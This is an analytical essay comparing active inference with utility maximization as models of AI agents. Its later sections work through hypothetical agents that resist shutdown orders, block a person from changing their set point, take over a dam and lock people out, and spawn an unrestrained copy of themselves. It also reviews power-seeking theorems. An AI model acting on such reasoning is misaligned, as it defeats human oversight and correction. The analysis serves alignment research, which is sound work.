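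Philosophers have questioned the same rules for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* surveys alternatives to expected utility as accounts of how people should choose, not just how they do. A forum essay, *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5*, continues an earlier argument that independence is stronger than rational choice requires.

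### Defending the danger without the theorem

Even if the coherence argument worked, it would predict very little by itself. DragonGod observed that if a utility function can score whole histories instead of outcomes, every behavior maximizes some utility function, even the behavior of an agent that keeps losing money to traders. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that scores twitching highest.

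A more recent critic on LessWrong used this freedom to describe useful agents that would be much less dangerous. A designer could start with a trading program built only to maximize profit, then train a second program to copy its next trade if that trade is legal and otherwise to make no trade. The second program still maximizes a utility function that scores actions as well as results. A chess program that considers only legal moves can also play far better than any person, and it will never try to hack the computer it runs on. The critic concluded that decision theory doesn't prove that useful, powerful AI would be fatal.

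Some defenders answer that they never meant the theorem to be the whole argument. One explained that they start from the premise that people will want advanced AI to be useful for particular tasks and able to overcome a very wide range of obstacles, which already rules out goals like twitching. The defenders use coherence only after this step, to justify describing the agent with probabilities and utilities. The recent critic imagined Yudkowsky giving a similar reply, that agents which care about the state of the world will be easier to train than agents which care about how they act, and will outcompete them.

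The critic took that reply seriously. Training on results is much easier than training on conduct. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training one program and then a more law-abiding version could double the cost. It would also be hard to tell whether a very advanced system was following a rule against deceiving its trainers. Even so, the critic expected developers to pay for some restraint, because customers don't want an agent that breaks the law or wastes their money. The dispute is then about costs and incentives, so a theorem can't settle it.

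MIRI has also shifted its emphasis away from the theorem about utility. Its 2015 research guide recommended learning the theorem. The forum post *Consequentialists* quotes that guide and remarks that Yudkowsky seems to find the theorem far-reaching in a way that few others do. MIRI's 2025 statement of the problem relies on failures in training instead, so it would apply equally to an active inference agent that acquired the wrong preferences.

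DragonGod reached a similar position after rejecting the maximizer, and still thought most of the catastrophic risk from AI came from superhuman systems that act as agents. Bales also suggests that working out which goals an AI is likely to develop, if any, is sometimes more important than finding the right formal model of its decisions.

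## Can each theory be rewritten as the other?

Active inference and utility maximization can be rewritten as each other only in part. Beck told Byrnes that free energy agents and reinforcement learners map onto each other, and this holds for goals, since a theorist can convert a preference distribution into a utility function and back. But expected free energy also depends on how uncertain the agent is, and no utility function over outcomes can reproduce that part. If the two theories were fully equivalent, the objection to the maximizer picture would be about vocabulary, and conclusions about maximizers would apply to active inference agents too.

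### Log preference as utility

The conversion is simplest when the agent measures risk over its observations instead of over hidden states. The expected free energy of a course of action a is then:

G(a) = D_KL[ P(o | a) ‖ C(o) ] + E[ H[P(o | s)] ]

P(o | a) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe, C(o) is its preference distribution over observations, and the last term is ambiguity. Writing both terms out as averages of logarithms gives:

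G(a) = E[ log P(o | a) − log C(o) ] − E[ log P(o | s) ]

Now change the sign and put the two terms without C together:

−G(a) = E[ log C(o) ] + E[ log ( P(o | s) / P(o | a) ) ]

The fraction compares the probability of an observation in one particular state with its probability overall. If the action affects observations only by changing the state, then by Bayes' theorem:

P(o | s) / P(o | a) = P(s | o, a) / P(s | a)

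The new fraction compares how strongly the agent believes in a state after the observation with how strongly it believed in it before. The average of its logarithm is the agent's expected information gain, so:

−G(a) = E[ log C(o) ] + E[ D_KL[ P(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | a) ] ]

The negative of expected free energy equals expected log preference plus expected information gain. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove this identity in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026). If we define U(o) = log C(o), the expected log preference becomes Σ P(o | a) × U(o), the formula for expected utility.

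The conversion also works in reverse:

C(o) = exp(U(o)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(U(o)) over all outcomes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Utilities of 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one become preferred probabilities of 73% and 27%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* was describing this kind of conversion when they called the two "isomorphic", meaning that each translates exactly into the other, provided the utilities are bounded.

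However, multiplying all of a maximizer's utilities by ten changes none of its decisions, but it makes C sharper, which can change an active inference controller's decisions. With utilities of 1 and 0, the heater that works nine nights in ten has an expected free energy of 0.09 and the furnace that always works has 0.31. The controller picks the heater because its expected free energy is lower. With utilities of 10 and 0, the heater's figure is 0.67 and the furnace's is almost zero, so the controller picks the furnace. A maximizer would pick the furnace in both cases.

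The scale sets how much the agent will give up for information. The same commenter considered this a strength of the theory, because the formula determines the trade-off between exploring and pursuing the goal once a designer specifies how concentrated the preferences are. But choosing that concentration amounts to choosing the size of a curiosity bonus.

### Preferring a gamble to its best result

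The controller picked the heater because of the information term. If the agent can see the outcome perfectly, it will learn exactly as much as it didn't know beforehand, so its expected information gain is the entropy of its forecast. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write expected free energy for this case as:

G(a) = E[ −log C(s) ] − H[ P(s | a) ]

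The average is the expected surprise of the outcome under the agent's preferences. Suppose the preference distribution gives a warm room 90% and a cold room 10%. The three plans below then have these scores:

| Plan | Expected surprise | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for certain | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% warm, 10% cold | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Cold for certain | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The agent strictly prefers the gamble to a room that is certain to be warm, and also to one that is certain to be cold. No utility function over these two outcomes can represent these preferences. If a warm room is worth u and a cold one v, the gamble is worth 0.9u + 0.1v. This lies between u and v, so it can't be higher than both.

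It is hard to see why anyone would want such a goal. Another commenter on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* objected that someone who values apples at three units and oranges at one wants only apples, not a 75/25 split. Someone replied that the numbers work like prices, so a person who would never pay for an orange shouldn't claim to value oranges at one unit. But the objector could value oranges and still value apples more. Prices show how many oranges would make up for a lost apple, but they give no reason to turn down a guaranteed apple for a lottery that might produce an orange.

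The defender of active inference also suggested reading the probabilities as degrees of belief about what should happen. This doesn't justify the gamble either, because a host who is 75% sure that a guest would like an apple should bring an apple rather than draw lots.

A target distribution makes more sense as a description of how an agent divides its time. For example, a person may want to sleep for a third of each day without wanting to be asleep all the time. A utility function can still represent this preference by scoring whole days instead of single moments.

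We could try to save the translation by counting "warm after a gamble" and "warm for certain" as different outcomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues note that a reward that depends on the previous action becomes an ordinary reward if the description of the state includes that action. A utility function over these more detailed outcomes could score the heater's warm room higher than the furnace's. But the score would depend on the agent's forecast. If the agent learned that the heater works only eight nights in ten, the entropy of the forecast would change, and so would the utility of a warm room produced by that heater. The classic argument for AI risk is about agents with a fixed utility function, whereas this function would have to be recalculated whenever the agent learned something.

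### When active inference agents maximize reward

The preference for gambles almost disappears when the preferences are sharp. If the preference distribution gives a warm room 99.9999% and a cold room 0.0001%, the certain warm room scores about 0.000001 and the 90/10 gamble about 1.06. The agent now behaves like a maximizer. It still slightly prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a cold room to a certain warm room, but almost any other consideration would outweigh that preference.

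Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They start with a reward R(s) for each state and define the preferences as:

C(s) = exp(β × R(s)) / Z

The number β measures how strongly the agent is drawn to the most rewarding states. Putting this definition into the formula for expected free energy gives:

G(a) = −β × E[R] − H[ P(s | a) ] + constant

The entropy is at most 0.69 when there are two possible outcomes, but the reward term grows without limit as β increases. If a warm room has a reward of 1 and a cold one 0, the furnace beats the nine-in-ten heater once 0.1 × β exceeds 0.325. This happens when the preferred probability of a warm room passes about 96%.

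As β grows without limit, the plans that minimize expected free energy all maximize expected reward. Entropy then matters only when two plans have the same expected reward, in which case the agent takes the one that leaves more outcomes possible. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues describe this as keeping its options open.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and how each action changes the probabilities of future states. If some states are hidden, the agent must also infer them exactly. Real agents rarely meet these conditions, but this doesn't distinguish the two theories, since a utility maximizer with mistaken beliefs can also miss the best plan.

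The theories differ more seriously when the agent plans several steps ahead. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues compare active inference with backward induction, which starts from the end of a problem and works back. For example, someone who wants to be at the grocery store reasons that they must drive there, so they should put on their shoes now. Backward induction finds the best action for every situation that could arise at each step. Standard active inference instead lists complete sequences of actions, gives each sequence a weight of exp(−G), and adds up the weights of all sequences that begin with the same action. The agent then takes the first action with the largest total. The researchers prove that this procedure maximizes reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further.

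The standard procedure can miss the best plan because it fixes later actions before earlier ones have revealed anything. Suppose a controller can either use a spare heater that works 60% of the time or open a fuse box in which one of two fuses has blown. Each fuse is equally likely to be the blown one, and there is time to replace only one. Opening the box and replacing a fuse chosen in advance works half the time, whether it is the left or the right, so with sharp preferences the standard procedure favors the spare heater. A controller that opened the box, looked, and replaced the blown fuse would always succeed, but the procedure doesn't include that plan among its options.

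A newer version, sophisticated inference, does make plans of this kind. It starts from the last step, works out what the agent would do in each state it might reach, and uses the answers to score earlier actions. With sharp enough preferences, it matches backward induction over any finite number of steps. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard version on most tasks that involve collecting reward, though in practice the algorithm infers hidden states only approximately.

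Whether an active inference agent maximizes reward depends on which algorithm it runs and how sharp its preferences are. Developers who want an agent to finish jobs reliably have reason to choose the recursive algorithm and sharp preferences, and both choices make the agent more like a maximizer.

### Starting from the utility maximizer

Economists have based their theory of choice on expected utility since the mid-twentieth century. Some active inference writers hold that their theory includes expected utility as a limiting case. Kuhn (2025) tests this claim in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* and notes its importance for economic policy, which relies on a picture of welfare that adds up individuals' utilities. If the claim were true, this picture would cover only a small part of optimal behavior.

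Kuhn first objects that the published comparisons use an unusually simple maximizer, whose utility equals its reward. Economists usually apply a utility function to the reward, so that a second dollar can be worth less than the first. Diminishing utility alone can make an agent seek information before it acts. In the T-shaped maze, guessing an arm brings a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and reading the cue first brings 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between these plans. If its utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and reading the cue has a utility of 1, so the agent reads the cue even without a bonus for information.

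In another of Kuhn's examples, the maximizer can be more cautious than the active inference agent. A paraglider must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. One is 1 kilometer high, and the paraglider has a 60% chance of reaching the top. The other is 1.5 kilometers high, with a 40% chance. A failed climb ends in the chasm, with a reward of zero. Both plans have an expected height of 0.6 kilometers and the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose preferences come directly from the heights is indifferent between them. A maximizer with square-root utility scores the lower mountain at 0.60 and the higher one at 0.49, so it chooses the safer climb.

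An active inference designer could get the same choice by basing the preference distribution on the square root of the height. Kuhn sees a philosophical drawback, which is that the preferences would then reflect one agent's personal attitude to risk. That fits poorly with a theory meant to derive behavior from physics.

Kuhn then looks for a maximizer that would behave like an active inference agent, and finds one in a theory of limited rationality. This agent has default expectations P about what will happen and pays a cost for moving away from them to a new distribution Q. It maximizes:

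F(Q) = E_Q[ U(s) ] − (1/β) × D_KL[ Q ‖ P ]

When β is large, departures from the default are penalized only slightly. The best distribution is proportional to P(s) × exp(β × U(s)), a compromise between what the agent expects by default and what it wants. Kuhn treats this distribution as the agent's goal and has the agent choose the action whose predicted distribution over states is closest to it. When the agent can observe every state, active inference uses exactly this rule.

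When some states are hidden, the two agents differ slightly:

bounded maximizer's score = G − E[ H[P(o | s)] ]

Kuhn subtracts the ambiguity term. Both agents try to bring about the observations they prefer, but the active inference agent has an extra reason to avoid places where its instruments are unreliable.

The agreement depends on Kuhn's assumption that the agent's goal is the same whatever action it takes, which requires one set of default expectations for all actions. The agent is then penalized whenever a plan's results differ from those defaults. If it expects a warm room half the time by default, a furnace that guarantees warmth incurs a penalty because it removes all doubt. If each action instead has its own default, the results it normally produces, the furnace incurs no penalty. With utilities of 1 and 0 and a β of 1, the furnace is then worth 1 and the nine-in-ten heater at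 most 0.93, so the agent takes the furnace. Limits on thinking therefore turn a maximizer into an active inference agent only if the penalty also applies to certainty.

### Competing definitions of expected free energy

The translation between the theories is also unsettled because active inference researchers define expected free energy in more than one way. Champion and colleagues examine two definitions, one that measures risk over observations, as in the derivation above, and one that measures it over hidden states. They ask which definition can produce all four formulas in the literature.

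If risk is defined over observations, all four formulas follow, provided that the agent's preferences link states to observations in the same way as its model of the world does. But nobody has given a rigorous reason why an agent should minimize this quantity. If risk is defined over states, there is a justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. This definition yields only two of the four formulas. Neither is the sum of log preference and information gain, so the split into utility and curiosity depends on the definition that still lacks a justification. The score with risk over states is at least as high as the score with risk over observations, and the two are equal when each observation identifies its state exactly.

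Champion and colleagues leave open whether the definitions lead to different behavior, but a simple case shows that they can. Suppose the midnight controller gives a warm room a preferred probability of 95%, but its thermometer is broken and shows "warm" or "cold" at random. The thermometer would show each reading half the time even in a warm room, so the controller's preferred observations are also half "warm" and half "cold". Whatever the controller does, its forecast of readings matches this preference exactly and the ambiguity stays the same. A controller that measures risk over observations therefore has no reason to turn on the heater, while one that measures risk over states turns it on because this lowers its risk from 1.50 to 0.02.

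A designer can't always avoid the problem by setting both kinds of preference. Champion and colleagues give an example that we can read as a thermometer that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the designer wants the thermometer to read "warm" 80% of the time. No preference about the room can produce this, because even if the room were always warm, the thermometer would read "warm" only 60% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives a warm room a probability of 200% and a cold room −100%.

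The disagreement about definitions does not affect the preference for gambles, because the controller in that example could see whether the room was warm. It does show that "log preference is utility" is incomplete unless we specify what the preference is about. A utility function over thermometer readings is a different goal from one over room temperatures, as Omohundro illustrated with his chess robot.

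### A reshuffling of terms

In the discussion of Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a user asked why a goal should be a probability distribution over future observations, as Leventov had described it, rather than a utility function. The user said that without some specific advantage, the change "just seems like mathematical reshuffling of terms".

Leventov replied that a utility function has to apply to something, and that a physical agent can apply it only to observational data. He added that the goals of real agents are almost never sharp, and argued that these two points together lead back to his definition. He also agreed that one can recover a utility function from active inference. The user dismissed the answer as obscurantism.

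Leventov's points are reasonable, but they don't show that preferences should be represented as a probability distribution. A utility function can also score observations and represent a goal that isn't sharp. Someone who likes coffee but doesn't mind tea might give coffee 10 points and tea 9. This person would always take coffee if both were equally easy to get, but would make little extra effort to get it. A preference distribution of 75% coffee and 25% tea also implies that the person would rather face a one-in-four chance of tea than be sure of coffee. Leventov's remark about sharpness gives no reason to believe this.

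The discussion began with an experiment in which researchers connected neurons in a dish to the video game *Pong*. Leventov accepted that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a method that rewards variety as well as success, could also explain the neurons' behavior, and that the two explanations are indistinguishable at that scale. His better reasons for preferring active inference are practical: its beliefs about the future are easier to interpret, and its models of small agents can be combined into models of larger ones. These are good reasons to choose a notation, but they don't show that agents described in active inference terms will behave differently.

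### Beliefs and desires

Some active inference writers attempt a more radical rewriting, in which an agent has no desires and acts only on its predictions. Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that an action needs both a belief about how the world is and a desire for how it should be. People change their beliefs to fit the world, but try to change the world to fit their desires.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2013), in *The lure of free energy*, tests the rewriting with the example of someone reaching for a slice of pizza. On the simplest version of the theory, the person predicts that they are already eating it and moves to make the prediction true. Schwarz calls this "clearly nuts". People reach for pizza because they know they aren't eating it and want to be. Someone who believed the slice was in their mouth would have trouble finding it on the plate. The theory would also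 have to explain why people's false predictions are so often about pleasant or useful things, and the natural explanation is that people have desires.

In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) add cases in which expectation and value conflict. A student may expect to fail an exam and still study because passing matters so much. Doctors design cancer tests to miss as few cancers as possible, even if this produces more false alarms. They do this because missing a cancer could be fatal, even though cancer is very unlikely in a routine test.

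Hemmatian and colleagues reject the possible answer that evolution has given people a deep expectation of passing exams and being healthy. They argue that this stretches the word "expectation" so far that nobody could test the theory. Schwarz also doubts that evolution would make creatures seek whatever is typical of their kind. Most of an insect's thousands of offspring die very young, but they don't try to die, and animals seek out mating even when it is rare in their lives.

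These objections apply only to some versions of active inference. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) separate two theories that critics and defenders often treat as one. In the first, the agent acts because it holds optimistic predictions that it does not revise. Friston's simulated car, which learned to expect the right path up the hill before it could steer, works this way. In the second, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, the agent uses expected free energy to compare its plans with preferred outcomes.

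Junker and colleagues describe an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein that agents have difficulty learning when their predictions resist revision. His example is an agent that drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If the agent could revise this prediction easily, a long thirst would teach it that it doesn't drink when thirsty. If it couldn't revise the prediction at all, it would keep drinking after learning that the water was contaminated. Adding exceptions for every possible circumstance would make the prediction impossibly complicated. An agent whose desires are separate from its predictions would only have to change what it wants.

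Agents that use expected free energy keep their beliefs separate from their preferences by design. The usual computer implementation stores the agent's model of the world in two tables of probabilities, one for what it will observe in each state and one for how its actions change the state. A third table, called C, holds its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but the entries in C stay the same, so it still prefers red.

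Textbook authors have nevertheless described these preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution. Whether such a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it. The agent updates its other tables to fit the world, but uses C to choose actions that change the world, so C functions as a desire. Schwarz had reached a similar conclusion about goals represented as probabilities, calling that version "much more plausible, and much less revolutionary". Hemmatian and colleagues also exempt models with an explicit preference distribution from their criticism.

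An active inference agent of this kind therefore keeps its goals separate from its knowledge of the world, as a utility maximizer does, so that knowledge won't correct a bad choice of goals.

### Where the theories really differ

In March 2025, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo took a middle position, treating utility maximization as a special case of active inference and both theories as incomplete. The results of Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues support the first claim, though they show that the special case is a limit an agent approaches as its preferences sharpen. Kuhn shows that one can also start from expected utility and reach active inference by adding a cost. So neither theory is clearly more basic, and calling maximization a special case doesn't tell us how close to it a particular agent will be.

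Representing a goal as a probability instead of a score, or calling a preference a belief, only changes the notation. The theories differ in substance because an active inference agent values uncertainty about what will happen if it can find out later, and avoids situations in which it can't. No fixed utility function over outcomes reproduces both tendencies. We could detect the difference by offering an agent the choice between the heater and the furnace. Observing ordinary exploration would be much less informative. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open, but they point out that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so a good maximizer would do it too.

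The difference is also limited in size. If the agent can see two possible outcomes, uncertainty is never worth more than 0.69 nats, while the designer can make the gap between a good outcome and a bad one as large as they like by sharpening the agent's preferences. Whether such a small difference could make an agent safer depends on its preferences and on how sharp they remain if it can rewrite itself.

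## Does a different objective remove the drive for control?

Replacing expected utility with expected free energy does not remove an agent's drive for control, though it can set a point at which the agent has enough. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call their theory a recipe for safe decision-making, partly because users can write an agent's goals into its model of the world. But the theory can describe agents that behave exactly like reward maximizers, including ones that would take over a power station. An active inference agent's safety therefore depends on its preferences, which affect its drives for survival, resources and control in different ways.

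### Survival

Active inference comes closer to building in self-preservation than any other drive. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) locates an agent's "survival instinct" in its set points, the values that its preference distribution makes likely. An animal's set points describe its own body, so keeping to them is nearly the same as staying alive.

A machine's set points can be about something other than the machine itself. If a heating agent has preferences only about a room's temperature, a warm room is evidence for its model no matter who warms it. This agent has a reason to stay switched on only if the room would otherwise get cold, which is the kind of reason Omohundro gave for the chess robot. In their white paper, Friston and colleagues recommend a more lifelike design, with preferences about what happens to the agent itself. Following that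 advice may give the machine a second reason to survive, which applies even when a replacement would do the job better.

Whether the machine resists shutdown then depends on the probabilities its preferences assign to being switched off and to disobeying an order. Suppose these are 0.1% and 1%, and treat the two as independent. Obeying a shutdown order has a risk of about 6.9, and successfully resisting has a risk of about 4.6, so the machine resists. If the designers raise the preferred probability of being off to 10%, the risk of obeying falls to about 2.3 and the machine obeys.

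Kiefer also examines a rival theory, the maximum occupancy principle, in which an agent has no preferences and tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. Its proponents argue that such an agent would stay alive because death would end its options. Kiefer objects that this result depends on their simulations representing death as a single state that never changes. Real death, Kiefer argues, breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings, which increases disorder. An agent that sought only variety should therefore find death attractive, unless its designers had already separated it from its environment.

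Other researchers hope that machines modeled on living things would accept correction easily. Roland Pihlakas and a co-author who posts as Three Laws (2025) argue for this without relying on active inference in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. They do use the same biological idea, homeostasis, in which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and hunger within a healthy range. They expect a homeostatic agent to assume that people may change its set points. It would then have little reason to plan far ahead, or to prevent a change once it had met its current needs.

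But a designer has to build that assumption into the agent. Suppose a heating agent prefers a room temperature of 20°C for the next month and sees a person about to turn the dial down to 10°C. The agent can predict a month of cold, so it has a reason to block the dial. The designer could instead have it prefer whatever temperature the dial shows, but then the agent could satisfy its preference by turning the dial to match the room.

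### Resources

Satiable goals are supposed to prevent unlimited accumulation. Pihlakas and Three Laws propose giving an agent several needs, each with a target, and penalizing the square of its distance from each one:

Loss = Σ w × (x − t)²

Here x is the amount the agent has of something, t is the target amount and w is the importance of that need. Suppose an agent needs one unit of food and one of water, and both have a weight of 1. If it only added up its supplies, two units of food and no water would be as good as one of each. Under the squared penalty, two units of food and no water have a loss of 2, while one of each has a loss of zero. Three units of food and no water have a loss of 5, because the penalty also applies to excess.

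The heating agent with preferences about warmth and noise minimized a sum of this kind. A utility maximizer does the same if its utility is the negative of the loss, so designers can use this protection against hoarding with either theory.

Pihlakas and Three Laws predict that a homeostatic agent will rest once all its needs are close to their targets. However, they concede that its appetite for money, or for guarantees against future risks, could still have no limit. Bostrom's machine kept checking its 32 paperclips for a similar reason. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner gives the more extreme example of a superintelligent theorem prover that might turn the Earth into computing hardware to be as sure as possible of proving one conjecture.

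Pihlakas and *Three Laws* answer that securing one target has diminishing returns, so an agent with many needs would eventually gain more by attending to another need. This helps if the other needs include what people care about and the agent weighs them correctly. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents simple simulated environments for testing whether agents respect such limits.

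The worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong argued that becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way for a satisficer to reach its target, so we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

A reader gave an example in which a satisficer must rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can turn them down to get 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her target. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

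The example works only because Sally can't commit in advance to refusing the 9 paperclips. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy at the start wouldn't need to rewrite itself, though in this game it would behave like a maximizer. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. So Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer when its target is hard to reach, a weaker conclusion than the title suggests.

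A satisficer could also cause trouble while remaining a satisficer. One commenter noted that building a machine to gather resources is often a simple way to meet a target, and the machine may carry on after its maker is satisfied. A reader of the homeostasis post described a lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It finds guarding the bin too much work, so it rents a server and runs a copy of itself with the laziness removed. The post's author replied that this could happen, but that making the copy would have a downside for the original agent, which would be accountable for any damage the copy did. That reply works only if someone can hold the agent to account, or if the agent's own needs include avoiding such damage.

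### Control over people

An agent with a satiable goal can still have an insatiable desire to secure that goal. Suppose the water level in a reservoir must stay within a safe range for 100 years. If people run the dam, the chance of failure is 1% each year. If an AI system takes over the dam and locks people out, the yearly chance falls to 0.1%. The chance of getting through the century without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% with people in charge and 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90.5% with the AI in control.

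A utility maximizer that cares only about success takes over, because 90.5% is more than 36.6%. An active inference agent compares each forecast with its preferred probability of success, c. If it can see whether the water stays in range, only the risk matters, which for two outcomes is:

Risk = p × ln(p / c) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − c))

The forecast probability of success is p. The table shows the risk for two agents, one that prefers a 99% chance of success and one that prefers 40%. It also includes two cases where the AI exerts tighter control to make failure even rarer.

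| Who runs the dam | Yearly failure | Success over 100 years | Risk if c = 0.99 | Risk if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 36.6% | 2.27 | 0.002 |
| AI | 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| AI, tighter control | 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.000 | 0.86 |
| AI, tightest control | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.91 |

The agent that prefers a 99% chance of success takes control. If the only options were the first two rows, any agent that preferred a chance above about 65% would too. The 99% agent has no use for extra water, and it minimizes expected free energy as active inference writers recommend. Neither feature protects the people running the dam, because the agent can still improve its score by making failure less likely.

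Alignment theorists can't treat this agent as a maximizer, though. Once it has a 99% chance of success, it rates tighter control as slightly harmful, whereas a maximizer would tighten control again if the drawbacks were small enough. The agent that prefers a 40% chance wouldn't take control even if doing so had no drawbacks. A satisficer with a target of 30% would accept either arrangement, but the agent that prefers 40% would rather leave people in charge.

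That doesn't make a weak preference for success safe. If people already ran the dam well enough to give it a 90.5% chance of lasting the century, the agent that prefers 40% would have a reason to sabotage it. Customers would also be unlikely to buy a dam controller designed to accept a 60% chance of failure. If they asked for a preferred probability of 99.9999%, the agent would keep tightening its control until the yearly chance of failure was about one in 100 million.

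The period that a preference covers can matter as much as its strength. If the designer asks for a 99% chance of success in each separate year, and the years are independent, this is the same as preferring a 36.6% chance of success over the century. People already achieve exactly that rate, so the agent leaves them in charge. A designer who writes "99% reliable" without thinking about the period could therefore get either an agent that cooperates or one that seizes the dam.

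The designer can also add a preference for people to stay in charge. Suppose the agent that prefers a 99% chance of success also prefers only a 1% chance that people lose control. Taking over would then add about 4.6 to the risk and remove only 2.1, so the agent doesn't take over. But if the designer also raises the preferred chance of success to 99.9999%, taking over removes 7.1, which is more than it adds, so the agent takes over.

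### Free energy and empowerment

Some writers link active inference to control more directly, through empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. Kiefer cites an earlier claim by Friston and co-authors that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". Kiefer derives from empowerment alone both a drive to make observations clearer and a drive to control states of the world. If this derivation applied to active inference agents generally, the drive for control would be part of their objective.

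An active inference agent doesn't always choose the option that gives it more control. Suppose an agent doesn't care whether a lamp is on or off, so its preference distribution gives each state a probability of 50%. It can use a switch that reliably turns the lamp on or off, or a device that sets the lamp at random. The switch gives the agent 0.69 nats of empowerment and the device gives it none. But using the switch to turn the lamp on makes one outcome certain, which differs from the 50/50 preference and has a risk of 0.69 nats. The random device matches the preference exactly, so its risk is zero. If the lamp is always visible, the agent chooses the random device.

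An agent without strong preferences therefore differs from one that ignores risk. The link to empowerment appears only when a theorist removes the risk term, which contains the agent's goals. Kiefer's derivation also has a gap. It measures an agent's influence as the entropy of its plans minus the entropy of the results given those plans. This equals the mutual information only in special cases, such as when each plan reliably leads to its own distinct result. An agent that chose at random between two buttons that do nothing would still score 0.69 on Kiefer's measure.

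*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity and empowerment, and sorts the classic instrumental goals under these two headings. Resource acquisition and freedom from interference come under empowerment, and self-preservation comes under both. Kapelko found no instrumental goal that didn't fit. This finding resembles the view of Leventov, who equates instrumental convergence with free energy minimization. But it is weak evidence about active inference, because Kapelko's definition of an agent already includes a drive for control, so we would expect power-seeking to fit.

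An active inference agent seeks control mainly because it has sharp preferences, as in the examples of the reservoir and the household robot that locked the bedroom door, and because it tends to avoid unclear observations. Kiefer acknowledges that an active inference agent's preferences can work like explicit rewards. When they do, we should expect the agent to seek control for the same reasons a maximizer would.

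### How strong is the argument for maximizers?

So far, the comparison has taken for granted that utility maximizers would seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the best-known mathematical support for this. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some means, such as money, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
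- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those means.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

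One model Thorstad examines, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. They prove that an agent will drain resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can use them to improve another. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares more about the coffee than the beans. The model's predictions for people depend on how much weight the agent gives the region where they live. If the designers give that region the most weight, the agent drains other regions for people's benefit.

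In another model, Turner and colleagues counted the reward functions that would favor each choice. For example, an agent might be able to enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room leads to further choices, while shutdown is a single state that never changes. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, more shuffles favor entering a room than shutting down. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

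Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If the agent would go, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would instead realize that Dreamland's states are much alike and see no point in having so many of them, but then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

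Thorstad also objects that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent will disempower humanity, and that these models describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even if there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

These objections show that the theorems provide little support for predictions of catastrophe. They don't show that maximizers would be safe, and Thorstad suggests that less formal arguments might still succeed. He mentions a bounded utility function as one remedy, but it would not protect the people at the reservoir. A utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure is bounded, yet taking control still raises the agent's expected utility from 0.37 to 0.90.

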